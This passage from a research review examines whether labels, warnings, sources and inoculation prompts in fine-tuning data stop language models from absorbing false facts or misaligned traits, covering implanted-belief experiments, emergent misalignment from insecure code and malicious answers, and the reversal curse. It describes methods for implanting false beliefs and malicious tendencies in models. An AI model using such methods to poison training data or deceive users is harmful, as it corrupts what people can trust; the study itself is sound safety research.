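A label therefore protects the model if it makes the false text likely, and a label that would make a person doubt the text may not do that. "The next sentence is false" probably gives little protection, because thousands of false sentences could follow. "The next sentence wrongly gives the oven temperature as 450 °F" should work much better, because it lets the model predict the text almost word for word. The first row could represent a reliable source. The false claim is more surprising coming from a good cookery school, so the model has to change more to predict it, and more of the change carries over to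 unlabeled questions.

Several researchers have proposed versions of this idea to explain inoculation prompting, in which a developer adds an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait during training and removes the instruction afterwards. Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, measure how much an instruction raises the log-probability of a training response, and argue that training then only has to account for the rest. In the last row of the table, the loss on the claim would be 4.02 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) without the label, and the label reduces it by 4.00. Tan and colleagues (2025), in one of two papers called *Inoculation Prompting*, similarly suggest that an instruction which already elicits a trait reduces the pressure on the model to express it generally.

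The other paper of that name, by Wichers and colleagues (2025), has a formula with the same structure as the toy model:

$$\text{change without the label} = k \times (\text{level that training rewards} - \text{level with the label before training})$$

In the toy model, $k$ is 0.5 on the log-odds scale. Wichers and colleagues estimated it for GPT-4.1 mini by fine-tuning the model on responses with traits such as playfulness and brevity, with and without instructions asking for them. Across 32 comparisons, $k$ was consistently close to 1, and a bit lower for the largest changes. They scored traits from 0 to 100, not in log-odds, so the two values of $k$ aren't strictly comparable, but real labels seem to absorb much less of the change than the toy label does.

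That isn't surprising, because a labeled and an unlabeled text about cakes share a topic, a language and a style, which involve far more than one weight. If nine weights were active in both texts and only one was specific to the label, the shared weights would receive 90% of the change, and the unlabeled probability would end at 96% instead of 50%. The result also depends on the step sizes. If the label's weight moved three times as fast as $a$ in the two-weight model, the unlabeled probability would end at 12%. The even split is an assumption, because common training methods scale the steps of different weights differently.

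### Measurements inside a real model

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, made the measurements that come closest to testing the toy model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on malicious answers to ordinary questions, with various instructions added during training. When the instructions were random sentences or neutral requests, the model without them afterwards was still 95% to 97% as malicious as if there had been no instruction at all. The two-weight model would predict about half, and the version with nine shared weights about 98%. (The number nine was arbitrary, though, and a judge's score for malice is not a probability.)

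Instructions to be evil worked much better and changed the training signal roughly as expected. Before any training, they reduced the average loss on the malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.36 nats per token, while neutral instructions raised it slightly. Grant and colleagues also measured how strongly the gradient pushes the model's internal vectors in a direction associated with evil answers. The push fell from 0.012 to 0.002 with the evil instructions and stayed at about 0.015 with neutral ones.

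Another of their experiments is evidence against treating that direction as the real counterpart of $a$. When they removed the gradient along that direction throughout training, the evil instructions protected the model just as well, and without any instructions the model still became malicious almost as quickly. The reduced loss is consistent with the toy model's explanation, but the general tendency to be malicious must involve many directions, and nobody has isolated the part that a label absorbs.

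*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a looser link between leakage and internal change. Its experiments train a new word as the label and compare this with other ways of inoculating a model against reckless advice. With no system prompt, models tended to leak more the further their internal state at the start of an answer had moved in a reckless direction. The rank correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.94, each over only six training variants.

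Results also differ for labels that don't predict the text. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with a fixed but irrelevant prompt sometimes suppresses a trait once the prompt is removed. In the toy model, an irrelevant label absorbs part of the change, so both results are possible if the label's share varies with the model and the data. An experimenter who removes a label and sees less of a trait therefore can't conclude that the label's meaning caused the reduction.

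### Narrow data and high learning rates

Most experiments on labels fine-tune a model on a narrow set of texts, which might itself cause some of the leakage. This explanation has three versions.

Narrow data leave most of the model's behaviour unspecified. In the toy model, for example, the labeled documents don't determine $a$. But we can't predict from this which of the possible solutions training will find.

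Another is salience, meaning that the topic of the training data becomes prominent everywhere. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal vectors of fine-tuned models and their originals on the first few tokens of random web text. In a small model fine-tuned on the false cake documents, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", although the web text was unrelated to baking. They regard this as overfitting, because a model trained only on documents about cakes can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. When they undid the change, the models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of the three they tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

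Mixing in unrelated web text mostly removed this trace, and even one web text for every ten synthetic documents made a large difference. The implanted belief largely survived in two of the three models but weakened considerably in the smallest Llama model. In the two-weight model, unrelated text would change neither weight, because such text never involves the claim. One could add a third weight that is active in all text. Web text would then keep that weight low without changing $a$, so the trace of cakes would disappear from unrelated text, but the model would still give the wrong temperature when asked. This fits the smallest Llama model less well than the other two, because the belief weakened there too.

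In the remaining version, the cause is a high learning rate, which means large gradient steps. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 times the default learning rate. This eliminated 76.5% of the emergent misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. In open models, stopping early often had a similar effect. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task before any misalignment was detectable.

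The toy model partly explains this. As the labeled probability rises from 95% to 98%, the unlabeled one rises from 37% to 50%, so the last part of training mostly adds leakage. In this account, a low learning rate helps only because training doesn't get as far. But the toy model also leaks from the start, with an unlabeled probability of 29% by the time the labeled one reaches 90%, so it can't explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no misalignment at that stage. Early stopping also doesn't always work. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, broad misalignment appeared much sooner, and they could never avoid it while keeping 90% of the task performance.

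Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that smaller steps might also let a model find a narrower solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules, and searched for a run that had a lower training loss than another but behaved better in general. The differences they found shrank towards zero as they tested the models on more questions. The two papers are compatible if GPT-4o's task score had levelled off while its training loss was still falling, which seems likely. But Zhang and colleagues tested schedules on only one model and one dataset, so a much lower learning rate could still produce a different solution.

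An experiment could separate these explanations by starting from the same labeled documents and changing one thing at a time:

- add unrelated web text
- add unlabeled documents that state the truth
- lower the learning rate, but train to the same loss

If salience causes the leakage, the web text should reduce the belief rate on unlabeled questions. If the missing contrast causes it, only the unlabeled documents should help much. If high learning rates cause it, and not just by taking training further, the third change should help. The unlabeled documents also teach the right answer directly, so the experimenter would need to check that the model still produces the false claim after the label.

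### What two weights can't represent

The toy model doesn't represent what a label means. If "the next sentence is false" and "the next sentence is true" both start at $b=0$, training treats them identically, and it would treat a page number the same way. A language model can understand the notice, but the toy model can only reflect this in the starting value of $b$. The toy model also can't represent a language model that learns the claim along with the fact that it appeared in a document marked as false, and recalls both when someone asks about ovens.

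Real models sometimes treat labels almost this crudely. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a special token marks the context in which a model learns to give risky advice. The model often still showed misaligned behaviour when the token was replaced with English synonyms or the instruction containing it was negated, although the effect's strength varied widely between training runs. Telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode", "sandbox mode" or "simulation mode", without the token, often elicited misaligned behaviour too. None of these phrases had made any difference before the training on risky advice.

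## The same facts in the prompt and in the training set

To take the notice in the cake document into account after training, a model would have to combine it with the claim and draw a conclusion that the document never states. In experiments with unlabeled facts, models usually draw simple conclusions from a fact when it is in the prompt. After training on the fact, they often don't, even when the conclusion is only the same fact stated in reverse.

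### Turning a fact around

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts put the name first and another thirty put the description first, each in 30 paraphrases. They then asked the largest model about the facts in both orders:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
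|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly an artefact of scoring, because a description is harder to match word for word than a name. Given the description of a celebrity whose name had come first in training, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random one, so it hadn't even partly learned the reversed facts.

The same family of models could reverse facts in a prompt. Given one fact and three worked examples, four sizes of GPT-3 scored 100% in seven of eight tests and 96.7% in the other. Those prompts were easy because they included the one fact needed. In a matched comparison, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues instead put the whole celebrity dataset in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt. Gemini still got nearly all the reversals right, while fine-tuning on the same dataset left its accuracy near zero.

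The training loss explains most of this. A sentence with the name first contributes the term $-\log p(\text{description} \mid \text{name})$, and no term rewards the model for predicting the name from the description. Someone who followed Bayes' rule couldn't learn one direction without the other. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely names, each with a 0.1% chance of having this description. If the chance for Daphne Barrington rises to 50% and the others stay the same, the chance that the description refers to her has to rise from 0.1% to

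$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 999 \times 0.001} \approx 33\%$$

A language model computes these two probabilities from different inputs, and nothing in training makes them match. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. When that model is trained only on forward facts, the part of its weight matrix that would store the reversed facts stays at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question scores no higher than any other.

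In two experiments, training a model on some facts in both orders did little or nothing to help it reverse facts it had seen in only one. Berglund and colleagues included a third group of celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, but this did not help the model reverse facts about the others. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Latent learning*. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 20,000 facts and on the reversals of all but 200 of them. It learned to reverse facts in its prompt, but its accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was still close to zero. In the experiment on capital cities by Jang and colleagues, by contrast, practice with other facts in several formats did help a model retrieve new facts in those formats, but the question always went from the country to the capital, as the training sentence did.

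Making the model predict the name from the description does help. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on texts that gave each fact twice, first with some words blanked out and then in full. Only the full version counted towards the loss, so when the name was blank in the first version, the model had to work it out from the description it had just read. It answered 45.0% of the reversed celebrity questions correctly, compared with almost none after ordinary fine-tuning. When they blanked out other words but never the name, accuracy fell to 0%.

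The order also matters for instructions. Berglund and colleagues trained early Llama models on 1,100 instructions about how to answer particular questions, along with examples of 1,000 of them being followed. For the other 100, the models gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time when the instruction named the question before the answer, but less than 7% of the time, probably by chance, when it named the answer first ("Answer with ... when you see ..."). So instructions in training data can work when enough examples accompany them, but even then a change of word order that a human reader would barely notice can make them useless.

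### Conclusions that need several facts

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues also built datasets to test other inferences. The simplest contained comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", from which the model had to recognize that glon are less dangerous than femp. Another tested syllogisms, in which two statements imply a third. For example, if all gruds are abmes and all abmes have fur, then all gruds have fur.

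The largest dataset described a hierarchy of 110 invented categories. Its structure followed the real world, with "gruds" in the place of dogs and "abmes" in the place of mammals, so the facts were consistent with one another although the words were new. The training documents left out some facts that followed from the rest, and multiple-choice questions with four options tested whether the model could supply them. There were four kinds of question:

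- a fact from the documents in different words
- a fact in reverse
- a conclusion from two facts
- any fact about a category for which the documents gave only the parent category

Putting the documents in the prompt worked better on average than fine-tuning on them, but the gaps were smaller than on the celebrity data. It hardly helped on the last kind of question. Fine-tuning also had some success with reversals here.

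That success may not mean the model had learned to reverse facts. A model that associates eagles with birds and birds with wings can choose "wings" in a question about eagles without drawing any inference. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues tested this with a larger version of the hierarchy and 64 options per question. A transformer trained from scratch did fairly well on held-out facts when such associations favored the right answer. It did worse when the wrong options came from the same branch of the hierarchy and so had similar associations. The form of the question probably matters too. Coda-Forno and colleagues included the hierarchy among their datasets but required the model to produce the missing term itself, and ordinary fine-tuning again scored near zero.

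The prompt's advantage has limits. A smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on syllogisms in the hierarchy when the facts were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Gemini's accuracy on the celebrity data with everything in the prompt also fell considerably when Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues replaced the names with nonsense words. They suggest that a long prompt is harder for a model to use when it is full of unfamiliar words. Fine-tuning may make such words more familiar, so their main comparison could understate the prompt's advantage with ordinary words.

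### Training on inferences from the prompt

If a model can draw a conclusion from its prompt, a developer can have it write that conclusion down and then train on the text. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues used this method to improve fine-tuning. They gave a language model the training documents, asked it for rephrasings and logical consequences, and added its output to the training data.

They did this in two ways. A local prompt presented a single sentence and asked what followed from it alone. A global prompt presented the whole dataset along with one target document, and asked for everything that followed from that document in light of the others. Take the invented fact "trillips are taller than zax", which serves as a worked example in the local prompt:

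| Where the sentence comes from | Sentence in the training set |
|---|---|
| Original document | Trillips are taller than zax. |
| Local inference | Trillips have greater height than zax. |
| Local inference | Zax are shorter than trillips. |
| Global inference, if another document says that zax are taller than femp | Trillips are taller than femp. |

The third row trains the model to predict "trillips" after "zax", which the original sentence never did. The last row, an illustration added here, joins two documents that the model would otherwise have seen separately in training. The dataset contains no new information, but training now teaches the model to predict conclusions that were previously only implicit.

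With the additional sentences, fine-tuned Gemini models of both sizes did better on all four kinds of question about the hierarchy. Global inferences generally helped most. Splitting the expanded documents into single sentences and training on each separately also helped. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that when a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model learns little from it. The same effect allowed a predictive label to protect the two-weight model, but here it hinders learning that we want.

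The method is related to context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a prompt as it would have answered with it. Its main weakness is that the developer has to anticipate which conclusions will matter. Learning both directions of a fact also doesn't seem to give the model a single, flexible version of it. When Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internal vectors of models that had learned to answer reversed questions, a fact and its reversal were far apart, as if the model had stored them separately. For models trained on the blanked-out texts, a linear classifier couldn't use the difference between two facts' vectors to tell whether the facts were reversals of each other or unrelated, though it could have missed a more complicated connection. Each inference in the training set may therefore help only with questions quite similar to it.

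Another approach is to wait until somebody asks a question, then find the relevant document and put it back in the prompt so the model can draw the conclusion there. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues gave their transformer relevant documents mixed with irrelevant ones during both training and testing, and it answered the missing reversals very well. But it also needed training texts in which a fact and its reversal appeared together. Without those, accuracy was only about 12%, so having the right document isn't enough for a model that hasn't learned to use it. The researchers also always included a relevant document, whereas a real system would have to find it.

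### Why other comparisons favour fine-tuning

Mosbach and colleagues' matched comparison, in which fine-tuning often did better than prompting, used models from Meta's OPT family with 125 million to 30 billion weights, which learned from 16 examples. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A harder test set for this task contained pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning, like "The baker thanked the waiter" and "The waiter thanked the baker". After training on a dataset called RTE, fine-tuned models with 6.7 billion weights were 12 percentage points more accurate on these pairs than prompted models of the same size. The gap was 11 points at 13 billion weights. At 30 billion, prompted models were 2 points more accurate, but the difference was not significant.

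Model size explains part of the disagreement, since small models make poor use of their prompts, but the task matters more. Mosbach and colleagues trained their models to answer a yes or no question about pairs of sentences, then tested them on the same question with new pairs. In the celebrity experiment, the model had to produce something in the test that it had never had to predict in training. Fine-tuning can work well for extending a trained answer to new inputs and still work badly for extracting a different answer from the training text.

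Ghosh and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They generated strings of symbols from artificial grammars and gave them to 18 open models, either in a prompt or as training data. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a random grammatical string than to one with a single symbol added, removed or replaced, so guessing gives 0.5. After fine-tuning on 512 examples, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the most that some models could fit, the averages for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Most models also scored higher with fine-tuning when both methods used the same number of examples.

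This advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed some of the grammar's rules before the test. Both methods then did about equally well, and they did well only on the grammar closest to the original. This test doesn't measure the same thing as the celebrity test, although people describe both as generalization. A string from a slightly different grammar doesn't follow from the training strings the way a reversed fact follows from the original.

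Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues found a similar contrast within their own paper. In an exploratory experiment, Gemini had to learn invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, such as turning $b^x$ into $x^b$. The test expressions combined familiar parts in new ways. With only a few examples, Gemini did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding more examples barely improved the results from prompting but steadily improved those from fine-tuning. So fine-tuning may well be the better choice for a skill with plenty of examples, even for a model that can reverse facts only when they are in its prompt.

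Similar scores can also hide different ways of solving a task. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), Confavreux, Singh and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B to sort pairs of numbers into two classes with meaningless names, either by putting examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning on the same examples in the same order. The two methods had similar accuracy but led to different errors. With examples in the prompt, the model tended to default to classifying pairs by which number was larger, even where the real boundary was different. If the examples strictly alternated between the classes, it continued the alternation and ignored the numbers. After fine-tuning, the model's vectors in the middle layers fell into two groups, one for each class, and much of the other information about the numbers was gone. Fine-tuning with adapters reduced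 this loss but didn't prevent it. The vectors kept that information when the examples were in the prompt.

An older experiment points the same way. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, distinguished generalizing by a rule from generalizing by similarity to examples. Suppose a red circle and a red square are both called "dax", and a blue square is called "wug". The simplest rule is that colour determines the name, which makes a blue circle a wug. By similarity it could be either, because it shares its shape with the red circle and its colour with the blue square. Small transformers trained on such data (with vectors in place of colours and shapes) always followed the rule when they had learned the examples during training. When the examples were in the prompt, the models chose each name equally often.

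This doesn't apply directly to language models. A model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule from its prompt, and one with a billion hardly did. Chan and colleagues didn't test what language models do after training on the examples. Still, both experiments suggest that a model retains from training mainly what helps it make the trained prediction, whereas it can use anything in its prompt to answer the next question.

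### From plain facts to labeled ones

None of the facts in these experiments had a notice, a source or a hedge, so the results can't show how much of a framing's effect survives training. The failures also differ in kind, because a model that ignores the notice when trained on the cake document acquires a false belief, while one that can't reverse a fact only lacks a true one. A general weakness in drawing conclusions from training data makes it more plausible that a model would ignore the notice, but the size of one gap is a poor guide to the size of the other.

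The reversal results suggest that a model should recall a notice from training more easily if the notice comes after the claim. In the cake document, the notice comes before the claim. A later question about ovens resembles the claim, so to recall the notice the model would have to go from later text to earlier text, a direction that training doesn't reward. In a prompt, a notice has more influence if it comes first, so the best position may differ between the two routes. Even in training data, a notice after the claim might not help much, since a model could answer "450 °F" and stop before the notice had any effect.

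Training on inferences could help with labels too, if the model that draws the inferences sees the notice and the claim together. It could then write "Bakers do not normally set the oven to 450 °F for a cake", and training on that sentence would teach the conclusion directly. But the local prompt has the model work on each sentence separately. Given the cake document, the model would restate the false claim as fact several times, without the notice.

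## False documents with warnings, disclaimers and credible sources

Labeling a training document as false can have almost no effect on whether a model comes to believe it. Slocum and colleagues put such labels on every synthetic document in several experiments, and the fine-tuned models still treated most of the claims as true. The labels reduced belief only in claims that were already absurd. How far this result applies to labels in general depends on how the models were trained and on how models treat similar claims in a prompt.

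### Implanting a false fact

Slocum and colleagues used 24 false facts, in four groups that differ in how plausible the model should find them in advance:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. |
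| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. |

The model's training data end at its knowledge cutoff, so nothing in them contradicts a fact from the last group.

Each fact comes with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model uses this description to invent types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises the documents. They average about 500 tokens each, so the 40,000 documents for one fact contain about 20 million tokens. Models usually learned the more plausible facts with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, while adding more continued to help with the egregiously false ones.

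Belief depth is their term for how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. It has three parts: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it sticks to the claim under challenge, and whether its internal vectors resemble those for true statements. To test the first part with the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery's kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They compared fine-tuning with the most convincing system prompt they could find. Both methods usually produced answers that fitted the false facts, although less reliably for the egregious ones. (A third method, which edits particular associations inside the network, mostly failed.)

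### What a model does with a false claim in its prompt

The fine-tuned models resisted correction more than the prompted ones. In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly in the fine-tuned models but substantially in the prompted ones. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions that the false fact would cause. The fine-tuned models mostly held on to the claim and often tried to persuade Claude, while the prompted models often gave it up. Even the fine-tuned models believed the egregious facts less firmly. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

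The first of these tests is a little unfair to prompting, because the claim and the instruction to doubt it are both in the input, so a prompted model can follow one and ignore the other. The debate test has less of this problem and gave a similar result.

Longer reasoning didn't help the fine-tuned models either. Slocum and colleagues tested a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and question its own knowledge, but it changed its position in at most 10% of cases.

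A model usually keeps track of where a bare claim in its prompt came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put single false facts between tags in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. In a test with 80 facts, 30% of the model's answers went along with the false fact, but only 8% did so without mentioning the prompt as the source. They count only the 8% as belief, which is a stricter measure than usual. This measure is also useful for studying framing, because an answer that includes "according to the information provided" still links the claim to its source.

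The evidence from inside the models is less clear, because two studies disagree about prompting. Slocum and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal vectors, then applied it to the implanted facts. In both prompted and fine-tuned models, it usually classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false, except when the false claim was egregious. Sutradhar and Roger translated vectors from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared often when the original model had a false fact in its prompt, but not when a model had been fine-tuned on that fact. The studies may disagree because their prompts differed. Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing of 20 long prompts, while Sutradhar and Roger used a single sentence between tags, which gives a model much less reason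 to accept a claim.

A stricter test did find a difference between true and false facts implanted by fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 of each in one smaller Llama model and trained a classifier to separate true from false on every topic except the one they were testing. It identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. They caution that a detectable difference needn't mean the model disbelieves the false facts, since it could come from quirks of the synthetic documents.

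### Notices of falsehood in the training data

The simplest notice described each text as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer one also summarized the false story and identified the parts that were false. Both reduced belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others. More conspicuous wording didn't change this, even when the notice described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". Slocum and colleagues also trained models on chats instead of documents, with the notice at the start of either the user's message or the reply. Again, it reduced belief only in the egregious facts.

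The model could understand the notices. When the experimenters asked it directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily picked out the disclaimer and recognized that the documents were false. Even without a notice, the original Llama model rated many of the synthetic documents as obviously artificial, yet it still learned from them. Slocum and colleagues also tried first training the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that explained synthetic document fine-tuning, but it learned the false facts just as well afterwards.

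These experiments may understate the effect of a notice. For the more plausible facts, belief on direct questions was already high after 10,000 documents, and the standard training set had 40,000. If a notice made each document count for a quarter as much, 40,000 labeled documents would have the same effect as 10,000 unlabeled ones, and the belief rate would hardly change. A weaker effect per document should show up mainly in the egregious facts, which need more documents, and those are the facts for which the notices made a difference. This is an inference, and the effects of individual documents may not add up so simply. Repeating the experiment with 2,000 labeled and 2,000 unlabeled documents would test the notice more fairly.

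The longer notice is also a problem for the two-weight model, in which a label protects the language model if it makes the false text easy to predict. The notice summarizes the false story, so it should do that. One possible explanation is that, if the training loss covers the notice, the language model must learn to predict the false story there, with no earlier text to help. The surprise would then only move from the document to the notice. Masking the notice from the loss would test this.

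### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues did prevent the belief when they fine-tuned a model on chats with a system prompt that contained the false story, labelled it false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When they removed this prompt for the test, the model no longer gave the false answers, even for plausible facts. A similar instruction at the top of documents prevented belief in the egregious facts and made the model less likely to choose the false story over the true one when it saw both, but it didn't fully prevent belief in the more plausible facts.

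They suggest that the instruction puts the model into a role, and that training then changes the part of the network used for role-play but not the part that normally produces true answers. The explanation under the two-weight model is simpler. An assistant model told to pretend would give the false answers anyway, so training has little left to change. Both accounts can explain why chats worked better than documents, because assistant models learn to follow instructions in chats. An experimenter could test the two accounts by trying to find a prompt that makes the false answers equally predictable without mentioning pretending. Only the second account implies that such a prompt would protect the model just as well.

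Some independent evidence suggests that role-play can leave a model's internal distinction between true and false mostly intact. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and measured how it represented false claims those figures would have accepted, such as that light travels through an aether. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character moved the claims by only 0.05, and the model stood by them just 14.2% of the time when challenged. More intensive training, on a written description of the character's outlook and the character's reflections about itself, moved the claims by 0.12, and the model stood by them 62.3% of the time when challenged.

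So role-play may protect a model less well as the training becomes more thorough. The comparison with the false facts is loose, though. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the instruction to play the character during their tests, so they didn't measure what remains without it. Also, 300 examples is a small dataset for synthetic document fine-tuning.

A model that is only prompted to pretend also seems to behave differently from one that believes. Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model, without training it, to pretend that the false story was true. It did so on ordinary questions, but did it less well when they also asked it to scrutinize its reasoning.

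### Sources in the documents

Earlier work had suggested that language models might learn more from documents that look reliable. To test this, Slocum and colleagues had Claude produce several versions of the same documents. One attributed the claims to real, well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to nobody in particular. The model learned the false facts equally well from all three. A fourth version replaced technical language with everyday language, which weakened the model's belief on some tests. But this change also made the documents more generic, and its effect was largest on a test that used highly technical text, so the loss of authority may not have been the cause.

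The content of the documents mattered much more than their stated source. In another experiment, the researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the false story in places, supported it only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the claims more directly each strengthened the belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic mattered much less. Variety was also important, but only for indirect questions. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description could answer direct questions about the false fact, but was much worse at working out its consequences.

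These experiments don't cover sources that a reader would distrust, such as a known hoaxer. Documents with no named source don't test this, and the closest test was the notice about Makebelievistan. As in the comparison with notices, 40,000 consistent documents may also make the belief so strong that no source could add much to it.

An informal experiment posted on a web forum offers very weak evidence that some attributions reduce a model's belief in a false document more than a bare denial does. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert who called the claim false, significantly reduced belief, while a plain statement that the document was false did little. But the experiment used only one claim, and the experimenter later put the difference down largely to the phrasing and to the model having learned to disbelieve that particular claim.

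### Tags that limit when a claim comes up

The short masked tag in standard synthetic document fine-tuning affects when the model mentions a fact much more than whether the model believes it. The tag has a different purpose from a notice of falsehood.

Without the tag and the added web text, a model trained on a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS might mention the drug when asked for advice about a career in health policy. The tag signals when to expect the implanted topic, and masking keeps the model from learning to produce the tag itself. Slocum and colleagues found that the tag and the web text together greatly reduced unwanted mentions while largely preserving the belief. When they also trained the model to predict the tag, belief fell on some tests.

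In another experiment, they told models that their recent fine-tuning had included some false information and asked what it was. Models trained without the tag or web text sometimes named the implanted fact, but they named it about as often when the question described the information as true. They named it because the topic was prominent, so their answers don't show that they knew it was false.

This kind of tag is the same whatever the document says, so the model can't get the claim from it. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 1,000 facts and tagged each document with a masked system prompt that stated the relevant fact. At the learning rate they chose, the model treated the false facts as true when they were in the tag, but without the tag it did so no more than before training. At two or four times that learning rate, the results with the tag were the same,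 but the model also began to treat the facts as true without it.

This fits the idea that a label protects a model when it predicts the text, provided the loss doesn't cover the label. It also suggests that the learning rate can determine whether a claim stays tied to its label. But the comparison with Slocum and colleagues is imperfect, because Sutradhar and Roger used at most about 500 documents per fact, instead of 40,000, and mixed in ordinary questions with the tag missing, empty or irrelevant.

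They aimed to make a model believe new facts that appeared only in the tag. The belief rate for such facts rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 other facts and 86% after 10,000. These beliefs were shallower than those from fine-tuning on a single fact, since the model gave them up more readily when a user insisted that reliable sources contradicted them. Still, the training changed how the model treated a claim in its prompt. It had treated the tag as a source to cite, but after training it often presented the tag's contents as its own knowledge.

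### Code marked "do not use"

Warnings about harmful content raise a similar problem, although they concern what a model should do and not what is true. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on insecure computer code, mixed with a larger amount of clean code. In one dataset, the insecure code appeared as if it were correct. In another, it came with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". Others described the weaknesses without any code, mentioned them only in passing, or left them out. Enkhbayar then asked each model for new programs, such as database queries, in which the weaknesses could occur:

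| Training data | Outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% |
| Insecure code without a warning | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with a warning | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the weaknesses, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

Every output from the model trained on warnings included a warning, but only 76.7% contained insecure code, so the model must have put warnings on some code without the weaknesses they described. That looks more like copying a format than understanding that the code is dangerous. But the training gave the model little reason to do anything else, because insecure code followed the warning in every marked example.

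The finding that warnings make no difference is weaker than it sounds. The percentages are consistent with 30 outputs per model, which would make the comparison 23 insecure outputs with warnings against 25 without. Samples that small are compatible with anything from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. The data do show that training on insecure code with warnings made insecure output much more common than it was before training. Training on descriptions of the weaknesses without the code was considerably safer, which is probably the most useful result for someone preparing a dataset.

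Enkhbayar also examined Gemma 2 2B, another small model, and found that an internal feature linked to running code was about equally active for insecure code with and without a warning. Enkhbayar concludes that models represent warning about something and doing it in the same way, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Both texts contain the same code, so any model should have features that respond to both, and it could represent the warning separately. Removing several such features during further training eliminated the insecure output, but removing them only when the model was generating text did not.

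Enkhbayar also tried correcting the trained model with prompts. Instructions to write secure code had no effect, but telling the model that its training might have been compromised brought the insecure output to zero. The starting rate in these tests seems to have been 7%, not 76.7%, so the instructions to write secure code could have lowered it by at most seven percentage points.

The experiment didn't include a comparison in which an unmodified model saw the same marked code in a prompt and then wrote its own program. It therefore can't show how much of the warning's effect was lost in training, or whether a model with three billion weights would have followed the warning even in a prompt.

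### Denials, sources and hedges in prompts

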